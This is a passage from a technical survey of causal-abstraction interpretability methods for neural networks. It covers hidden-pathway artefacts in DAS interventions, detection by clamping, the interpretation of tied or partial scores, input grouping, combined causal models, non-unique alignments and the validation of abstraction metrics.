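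Swapping single neurons has the same problem. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the neuron axes avoid this for every possible swap.

An off-distribution vector is harmless if its difference from normal activations doesn't affect later computation, for example because the next weight matrix maps that difference to zero. If the vector instead changes the answer through an unusual computation, that matters for a claim that the network normally uses the subspace, but it may not matter if a researcher claims only that the subspace can control the answer.

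Grant and colleagues give a small network in which an edit produces the intended decision through abnormal computation. The edited site holds four numbers, and three later units feed the decision. Class A inputs activate the first or second unit, while class B inputs activate none. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive, which never happens on ordinary inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes turns the class B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The decision changes to A, but only the third unit is active. In other contexts, the same edit can lead to a wrong answer, so a test on a narrow set of prompts may miss the problem.

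One remedy adds a term to the training loss. After a swap, the algorithm specifies which values the variables should have. The researcher averages natural vectors from inputs with those values, and the added term penalizes the edited vector's distance from this average. In the Boundless DAS experiment, small penalties reduced the distance from the natural distribution without lowering accuracy.

In a synthetic task, training on a version of this term alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was about 99.9% instead of 99.7%. The alignments also transferred better to classes absent from training. Grant and colleagues caution that staying closer to the natural distribution lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't rule it out. They also had no reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

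### Planting hidden pathways

Such methods are hard to test because nobody knows which successful interventions in a real network worked through the wrong pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by planting wrong pathways themselves in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B (124 million to 7 billion parameters). They evaluated 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

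The models did two tasks. In the gender task, they continued openings such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the subject-verb agreement task, they chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

A configuration has 24 planted units in an MLP layer after the site of the swap. Each unit responds to one direction $u$ in that layer's input $x$:

$$
a(x)=\max\!\big(0,\;u^{\top}x-b\big),\qquad b=\max_{\text{benchmark prompts}}u^{\top}x+\delta .
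$$

The threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the layer's input past the threshold activates the unit, which then shifts the answer. Liu and Chen repeated the run with the pathways switched off to find out whether a success depended on them.

The pathway has four versions. In the first, planted units write directly to the output. In the second, they drive one existing neuron, and in the third, they drive 64. These three versions are unit-visible, because at least one neuron or planted unit leaves its normal range when the pathway is active. In the fourth, called in-range, the planted units drive 128 neurons but keep each within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

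Liu and Chen then trained DAS on the modified models. The table gives the percentage of DAS's successes in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers.

| Model | Gender, unit-visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, unit-visible | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95 | 17 | 0.2–7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 | 18 |
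| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 | 38 |

On the gender task, DAS found the planted shortcut in every model and mostly used it instead of the network's own mechanism. In GPT-2, where the natural signal for agreement is strong, DAS largely did not use the planted shortcuts. The experiment shows that when a shortcut exists and is easier to exploit than the real mechanism, DAS tends to use it, and the result still counts as a success. It doesn't show how often such shortcuts exist in unmodified networks.

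The sites were all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS. Running it there helps avoid directions inside a component that the network's signal normally bypasses, but the intervention could still activate dormant units further downstream.

Liu and Chen also ran a search that excluded the site's 32 largest principal components and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If the genuine signal lies in what they excluded, this search should fail. On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and 76% to 100% of those successes ran mainly through the planted pathways.

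A training penalty that discouraged DAS from producing unusual activations in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model where it was tested. On the gender task, the share of successes running mainly through unit-visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. For the restricted search, 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still used these pathways, so the penalty can redirect a search only if the search has access to the real mechanism.

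### Testing downstream of the swap

An obvious way to detect wrong-route successes is to measure how far the edited vector lies from natural vectors at the same site. Liu and Chen evaluated such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-route success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

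Two measures, distance to the nearest natural vector and distance to the local plane through nearby natural vectors, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to natural vectors than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger change. Discarding the swaps with the most unusual vectors could therefore remove genuine successes and leave wrong-route ones in place.

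Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the swap.

1. For each possible answer, the researcher records the normal range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, cutting off the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. The researcher runs the swap and notes the answer and the logit difference $D$ between the two possible answers.
3. The same swap runs again, but this time the researcher clamps every later neuron to its normal range for that answer, one layer after another. The new logit difference is $D_{\text{clamped}}$.
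4. The score is the margin lost, relative to the typical margin $M$ on natural prompts:

$$
\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\;\operatorname{sign}(D)\,(D-D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{M}.
$$

For example, if the typical margin is 4 and clamping reduces the margin after the swap from 3 to 1, the score is 0.5. A score above 1 means unusual neuron activity supplied more than a typical margin. The test needs no labels for which mechanism was used, and departures that don't affect later neurons don't change the score.

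Clamping had an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model for unit-visible pathways. This is partly because Liu and Chen defined the right answer by switching the pathway off, and clamping a planted unit that is always silent does nearly the same thing. On the in-range pathways, which are the harder test, clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it scored 0.94 on agreement but only 0.54 on gender.

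A variant first moves each layer's activity to the nearest plane of natural activity, so it can detect unusual combinations of neurons. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 on in-range pathways in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2 on the gender task. A low suspicion score is therefore weak evidence that a swap worked through the network's normal computation.

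### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways, adding the indirect object identification task for all but Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions (full-vector swaps, average-difference edits and ordinary DAS) scored above 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, none did.

Restricted searches gave a different result in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen excluded only the largest principal component and the ordinary DAS direction, 49 of the 154 successes on agreement scored above 1. When they excluded the four largest components, 47 of 155 did, also about 30%. On gender, the same two exclusions gave 10 of 71 and 8 of 69.

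All of these cases came from the final token at layer 20 and involved normally active neurons pushed beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because later layers may compensate for clamping in ways that exaggerate the score.

By contrast, none of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B scored above 1 when the search excluded one component, although the search succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples. A search that still works after the best direction is removed may simply have found more of a genuine signal.

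The low figures for standard interventions are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. In the modified models, at a threshold of 1, the test caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes through unit-visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. It also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found DAS effects at sites where a whole-vector swap had no significant effect. These effects ran mostly through attention, which the test does not clamp, so their finding is compatible with the low figures.

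### How exposed each unit is

Direct measurements on subspaces show that this problem is serious when an easy hidden pathway exists. No comparable experiment covers whole heads, masked neurons or masked SAE features, so any ranking of the four units relies partly on inference.

A claim about a head chosen in advance is probably the least vulnerable to dormant directions. The swap replaces the head's entire output with a natural vector, and no search is involved that could mix a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The closest measurements are of other large units. Swapping GPT-2's whole MLP block did not reproduce the learned direction's effect, and none of Liu and Chen's successful full-vector swaps in unmodified models scored above 1.

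Heads have other problems, however. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's measured effect also includes its interactions with the state of other components. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, these interactions hide some components and inflate the measured effects of others. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that no direction within a single layer 8 head scored above 0% for name position, although two of that layer's heads belong to the published circuit.

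The cancelling problem can also affect neurons. Grant and colleagues describe a network whose output is the first neuron minus the second, plus half of the third and half of the fourth. The first two are always equal on natural inputs, so the last two determine the output. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Replacing only the base's second value with the source's gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1. The sign now matches the source's, even though the first neuron normally cancels the second. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice. Training could still produce a mask that exploits approximate cancellation, but there are far fewer possible masks than rotations, so the problem is probably smaller for neurons than for subspaces.

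Grant and colleagues measured SAEs using full reconstructions, which discard the reconstruction error. Feature swaps normally keep that error, as *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) describes, so the measured departure does not directly apply to them. SAE training does not use swap results, so an SAE's directions should be less likely than those of DAS to create a route through dormant units. However, keeping the base's error can itself produce an unnatural vector, and a mask can favour features for their accidental effects. SAE features are plausibly about as exposed to these problems as masked neurons, but nobody has measured this.

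If this ordering is right, the bias helps subspaces most. It could explain part of DAS's lead over masked neurons in MIB, but it gives little reason to doubt neurons' lead over SAE features.

### Checks before ranking

A researcher should run the same checks on every unit, since testing only the subspace would penalize it for receiving more scrutiny.

1. Swap the whole site on pairs where the algorithm predicts the source's own answer. If a part succeeds where the whole has no effect, investigate before counting the success.
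2. For a direction inside an MLP block, remove the part that the next weight matrix ignores, rescale the rest to unit length, and repeat the swap. A large loss is a warning, though the toy network shows that the test can't settle the matter alone.
3. Apply the clamping test to the successful swaps, both with plain ranges and with the version that detects unusual combinations. Report the share that score above 1.
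4. Plant pathways in a copy of the network and refit each unit there, including the masks. This measures how readily each search takes a shortcut, and whether the clamping test would notice.
5. Exclude the units or directions that the search selected, then search again. Apply the clamping test to any new successes, because they may come from a hidden pathway or from the rest of a genuine signal.
6. Retrain fitted units with a penalty on unusual downstream activity, or with a loss that aims for the network's own effect. An accuracy that survives is better evidence than one that collapses.
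7. Test the fitted units in new contexts, where a dormant side effect might change the answer.

The researcher can then recompute each score, counting the successes flagged by the clamping test as failures. Suppose a subspace scores 92% with 15% of its successes flagged, while neurons score 84% with 2% flagged. The adjusted scores are 78% and 82%, so the neurons now rank higher. The adjustment is approximate, because some flagged swaps may be genuine and the test misses most pathways whose activations stay within the normal range.

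## Reading partial scores and ties

Suppose a claim about an attention head and a claim about a subspace both score 80% for the same variable on the same 100 pairs, and neither score relies on hidden pathways. This tie doesn't show that the claims describe the same mechanism, because they may succeed on different pairs.

### How far two equal scores can disagree

Each claim fails on 20 pairs. If both fail on the same 20, they succeed together on the other 80. If they never fail on the same pair, 40 pairs have one failure each, and the claims succeed together on only 60. In general, if the two accuracies are $a$ and $b$, the share of pairs $J$ on which both succeed satisfies

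$$
\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\; J\;\le\;\min(a,b).
$$

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves these bounds for a language model and a compressed copy of it, and the same arithmetic applies to two sets of swaps. Where a tie falls within this range takes one more number to report. For example, the claims might succeed together on 72 pairs:

| | Subspace succeeds | Subspace fails |
|---|---|---|
| Head succeeds | 72 | 8 |
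| Head fails | 8 | 12 |

The two claims have the same result on 84% of pairs. Two unrelated claims that each succeed 80% of the time would match by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If both claims succeeded together on 80% of pairs, kappa would be 1. At 64% it would be 0, and at 60% it would be −0.25. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used kappa this way, under the name "error consistency", to compare people with image-recognition networks trial by trial.

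*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that kappa is hard to interpret when two methods differ in accuracy, because the gap limits how high kappa can go. For example, DAS scored 93% on the answer position in Gemma-2 and SAE features scored 65%. Even if DAS succeeded on every pair where the features succeeded, kappa would be only about 0.25.

Pairs that require no change can also hide a disagreement between two claims. Suppose a third of the pairs are of this kind and both claims pass all of them. If both claims score 80% overall, each succeeds on 70% of the pairs that do require a change, and they might succeed together on only 40% of those pairs. It is therefore better to tabulate each kind of pair separately.

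The table also treats all failures alike. In the salmon question, the algorithm predicts C. If swapping the head leaves the answer at D and swapping the subspace produces F, both swaps fail, but the first had no effect and the second copied the source's answer. A more direct test compares the two outputs with each other:

$$
\text{effect agreement}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal D}\mathbf 1\Big[\kappa\big(\mathcal N_{\Pi_1(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)=\kappa\big(\mathcal N_{\Pi_2(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)\Big].
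$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of pairs, and $\Pi_1(V)$ and $\Pi_2(V)$ are the units that the two claims assign to the variable $V$. The high-level causal model doesn't appear in the formula, so the test still works if the proposed algorithm is wrong. Two swaps that never change the answer would agree perfectly, so the researcher should compute agreement only on pairs where at least one swap changes the answer.

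High effect agreement shows that the units are interchangeable on these pairs, but they may still be different parts of the mechanism. For example, a head in layer 15 might write the position that a subspace in layer 17 holds. To check, the researcher can swap the head while keeping the subspace at its base value. If the head's effect disappears, the head works through the subspace, and the two claims describe successive stages of one process.

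### Finding the inputs on which a claim holds

A score of 80% could come from an alignment that works perfectly when both inputs in a pair come from a particular 89% of the inputs and fails on all other pairs, since 0.89² is about 0.8. It could also come from failures scattered over all inputs. The first alignment is a good explanation for a limited set of inputs, while the second may be wrong everywhere.

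Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, give a method for telling these cases apart.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and choose an alignment to examine.
2. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions. Link two inputs if both swaps produce the predicted output.
3. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. The search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely linked. It then removes the largest group found and can repeat the search on the rest.
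4. Train a classifier to predict an input's group, either from properties labelled by hand or from SAE features at the site.

The third step loosens Geiger and colleagues' 2021 group measure, which allowed no failed swaps. The fourth step guards against a circular result. A group chosen because its swaps succeed will score high by construction, so a membership rule that also works on new inputs is better evidence.

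Li and colleagues demonstrate the method on a logic task with a known formula. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to read six tokens and answer True or False. Let A mean that the third and fifth tokens differ, B that the first and sixth differ, and C that the second and fourth match. The correct answer is (A and B) or C, and the network gives it 99.7% of the time.

They began with a deliberately incomplete hypothesis whose only variable is the final answer. As expected, DAS found a nearly perfect site for it at the last token. It also found an earlier site, in layer 7, that scored about 0.78. When they grouped the inputs at the earlier site, "A and B" was false for every input in one group and true for every input in the other. Swaps usually succeeded within each group and often failed between them.

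The pattern makes sense if the earlier site holds only C. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so a site that holds C appears to hold the answer. But suppose "A and B" is false in the base input and true in the source, and C is false in both. The source's answer is True, so the hypothesis predicts True after the swap. Because the site holds the same value of C in both inputs, the swap changes nothing and the network still answers False.

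If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, a site that held only C would score 0.8125, close to the observed 0.78. "A and B" is true for a quarter of inputs, so 62.5% of pairs share the same value of "A and B", and every swap within those pairs succeeds. In the other 37.5%, half the swaps succeed because the source's C is true, which makes the answer True either way.

Only the group where the answer varies tests whether the site carries any information. In the other group, "A and B" is true and the answer is always True, so a swap that does nothing would score 100%.

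Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable. DAS found a nearly perfect site for it, along with an earlier partial one. Grouping the inputs at the partial site separated them by A, which suggested splitting the variable into A and B. This recovered the full formula, working backwards from the answer. However, the researchers knew the formula in advance, and one of their two classifiers used the true values of A, B and C. On an unfamiliar task, someone would have to work out what the inputs in each group have in common.

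### Entity binding and factual recall

The method also works on a pretrained model whose algorithm nobody designed. Li and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled one of the containers. To test whether the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name there, they swapped the full vector at the last token in layer 15.

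Only 24% of input pairs were linked. A link requires success in both directions, so the accuracy could have been anywhere from 24% to 62%. The grouping showed that the hypothesis holds when the question is about one of the first three statements or the last, but fails for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness in the middle by checking each position separately.

On new inputs, a rule based only on position picked out a group with an accuracy of 90%, and a classifier using SAE features reached 98%. Dictionary features can thus help identify where a claim holds, even if they make poor units to swap.

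The factual recall test gave a more negative result. Li and colleagues trained a subspace in layer 14 of Llama-3.1 8B to carry a city's language without disturbing its other attributes, but the subspace scored only 14.3% on held-out pairs. The method found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an accuracy of about 98%. The other cities formed a mixed group with a very low score.

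Those 98% scores are much less impressive than they look, because a swap between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the language. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general. If most of the successes come from pairs of cities that share a language, intervening on the subspace may score hardly better than making no intervention.

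Grouping can help interpret a tie between two kinds of unit, although Li and colleagues did not use it for this. If both a head and a subspace fail on statements in the middle of the list, the algorithm is probably missing something, and changing the unit is unlikely to help. If the head fails in the middle and the subspace fails at the ends, the choice of unit matters, and each claim may describe part of what the network does.

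### Combining algorithms that each cover some inputs

When a hypothesis holds on only some inputs, a researcher can add a second hypothesis for the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an analysis in which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly right or completely misleading. They propose a high-level causal model that uses different variables for different inputs.

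The main example is a GPT-2 Small model fine-tuned to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. DAS can find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, partial sums such as x + y have intermediate scores, and no single account of how far the addition has progressed fits every input. A combined model might represent a layer as already holding x + y for some inputs and still holding z separately for others.

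The combined model assigns any input it can't explain to a trivial algorithm, which computes the answer in one step and doesn't describe what happens inside the network. Assigning every input to this algorithm would give perfect accuracy but explain nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm with some internal structure. Requiring higher accuracy usually lowers coverage.

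To build the combination, they set a minimum accuracy and, for each algorithm, find the largest group of inputs on which it reaches that minimum. They assign the largest of these groups to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat.

In a second task, the network evaluates logical expressions with two truth values, such as "not (not True and False)", and there are 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with a required accuracy of 100%, the single algorithms in the comparisons covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a required accuracy of 80%, every algorithm, single or combined, covered all the inputs, so their coverage did not differ.

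Coverage of inputs overstates how many swaps the claim accounts for, because Pîslar and colleagues apply the accuracy requirement only within each group. For example, two groups of 24 inputs would cover 75% of the inputs but only 1,152 of the 4,096 ordered pairs, or about 28%. The search also chooses the groups by their success on the same swaps, and with only 64 inputs, there are no new inputs to test the groups on. A combination is more convincing when someone can state the rule that assigns inputs to algorithms, as with the first and last statements in the entity task.

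When a head and a subspace tie, a plot of coverage against required accuracy would be more informative than the two scores. As the requirement rises to 100%, a head that is perfect on most inputs and useless on the rest would keep most of its coverage, while a subspace that fails at random would lose nearly all of it.

### Many perfect alignments in one small network

Even a perfect score on every input does not establish which explanation is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to check nearly every possible alignment.

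In one study, researchers chose two algorithms for XOR by hand. For each algorithm, they searched the subsets of neurons that could hold its intermediate variables and the ways of reading those neurons' activations as true or false. They kept the alignments with an IIA of 100%, then dropped any whose readings covered a smaller range of activations than another perfect alignment. That left 159 alignments, with some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

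In another network of the same size, they listed 56 formulas for XOR built from "and", "or" and "not". Four of the formulas had perfect alignments, 12 in total. The four are more alike than the count suggests. If the inputs are p and q, the first two are

$$
\neg(p\land q)\land(p\lor q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((p\land q)\lor\neg(p\lor q)\big).
$$

Negating the two intermediate variables in either formula gives the other, and both formulas can be aligned with the same neurons. Swapping "p or q" between two inputs is the same operation as swapping its negation, so no interchange intervention could distinguish the two formulas, and they are probably not rival explanations. The other two formulas add redundant steps. The uncertainty about location is more substantial, because either of two neurons can be aligned with "p or q".

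The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, plausibly because the network had less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, and that choosing the simplest one wouldn't solve the problem. One response is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough for its purpose. Researchers who want a single explanation would need stricter criteria, such as a requirement to account for every part of the network and justify each part they leave out. Méloux and colleagues experimented on tiny networks and acknowledge that language models may differ, but they argue that anyone who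 expects the problem to disappear with scale should explain why.

### Several true descriptions at different levels

One reply is that a network can have several true descriptions at different levels of detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that people commonly describe computations this way. "Stochastic gradient descent", for example, names a learning algorithm that programmers can implement in many ways. A theory of explanation should allow for this, as causal abstraction does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds the idea into its definition of an "implementation" as a set of circuits that share one interpretation.

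The reply works well for many disagreements about units. In the BERT model that judged entailment, one subspace can represent a relation between two words while its parts represent the words themselves. Likewise, a claim about a head and a claim about a few directions in that head's output may differ only in detail.

Méloux and colleagues already accept that explanations with different aims or levels of detail can coexist. They compared explanations with the same aim and level of detail so that the alternatives would conflict. Two algorithms at the same level can still imply that the network computes different intermediate results.

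In the logic task, the formula (A and B) or C always gives the same answer as (A or C) and (B or C). Li and colleagues conclude that their network uses the first formula because they found a site for "A and B". That conclusion would be stronger if a search for "A or C" had failed, since a small network can align perfectly with more than one algorithm.

### Testing the measure where the right answer is known

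For most networks, nobody knows the right explanation, so there is nothing to check a score against. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) collected ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a computer processor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. They wrote invalid explanations for each system, then tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish the valid explanations from the invalid ones.

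Measures based on interventions did best overall. But in six smaller experiments designed to expose subtle errors, IIA detected only two.

| Error in the explanation | Detected by IIA |
|---|---|
| An omitted resource affects the number of prey | No |
| An omitted backup path can switch the output on | No |
| An intermediate variable has the wrong value, and a later step compensates | No |
| A variable supposedly drives the output but doesn't | Yes |
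| The rule is wrong for a value that ordinary inputs never produce | Yes |
| A variable drives the output but supposedly doesn't | No |

The third error shows why IIA can miss a mistake. The system doubles the input and adds 3, while the explanation triples the input, takes two thirds of the result and adds 3. If the base is 1 and the source is 4, swapping the intermediate variable gives 8 + 3 = 11 in the system and (2/3) × 12 + 3 = 11 in the explanation. The outputs match for every pair, so IIA doesn't detect the wrong intermediate value. In a neural network this would hardly count as an error, since a neuron's activation isn't expected to equal the variable it represents.

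The last two rows are puzzling. In the final experiment, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes the output directly as 3x + 2. Swapping m from x = 4 into x = 1 makes the system give 14 while the explanation gives 5, so an ordinary interchange intervention should reveal the error. In the fifth row, no ordinary source input could supply the value needed to reveal the error. The standard formula would therefore detect two of the six errors, as in the published results, but not the same two. The published pattern probably depends on how Méloux and colleagues sampled or implemented the swaps, and is weak evidence about which errors IIA misses.

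The first two failures don't depend on this detail, because interchange interventions don't test the parts that an explanation omits. Méloux and colleagues propose a new measure, Causal Abstraction Error, which also disturbs the omitted parts and sets variables to values that ordinary inputs may never produce. It detected all six errors, and about 30 interventions were enough for most systems. When it didn't disturb the omitted parts, it missed the same two errors. Only two of the ten main systems have omitted parts, so most of the evidence for this step comes from the small experiments.

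Applying the new measure to a tie between a head and a subspace would require more than the two claims usually provide. A claim that certain units hold the answer position doesn't imply that the rest of the layer is irrelevant. The rest may hold the option letters or the question, in which case disturbing it would break the network even if the claim were true. The measure suits circuit claims better, since a circuit is supposed to list every part that matters for the task.
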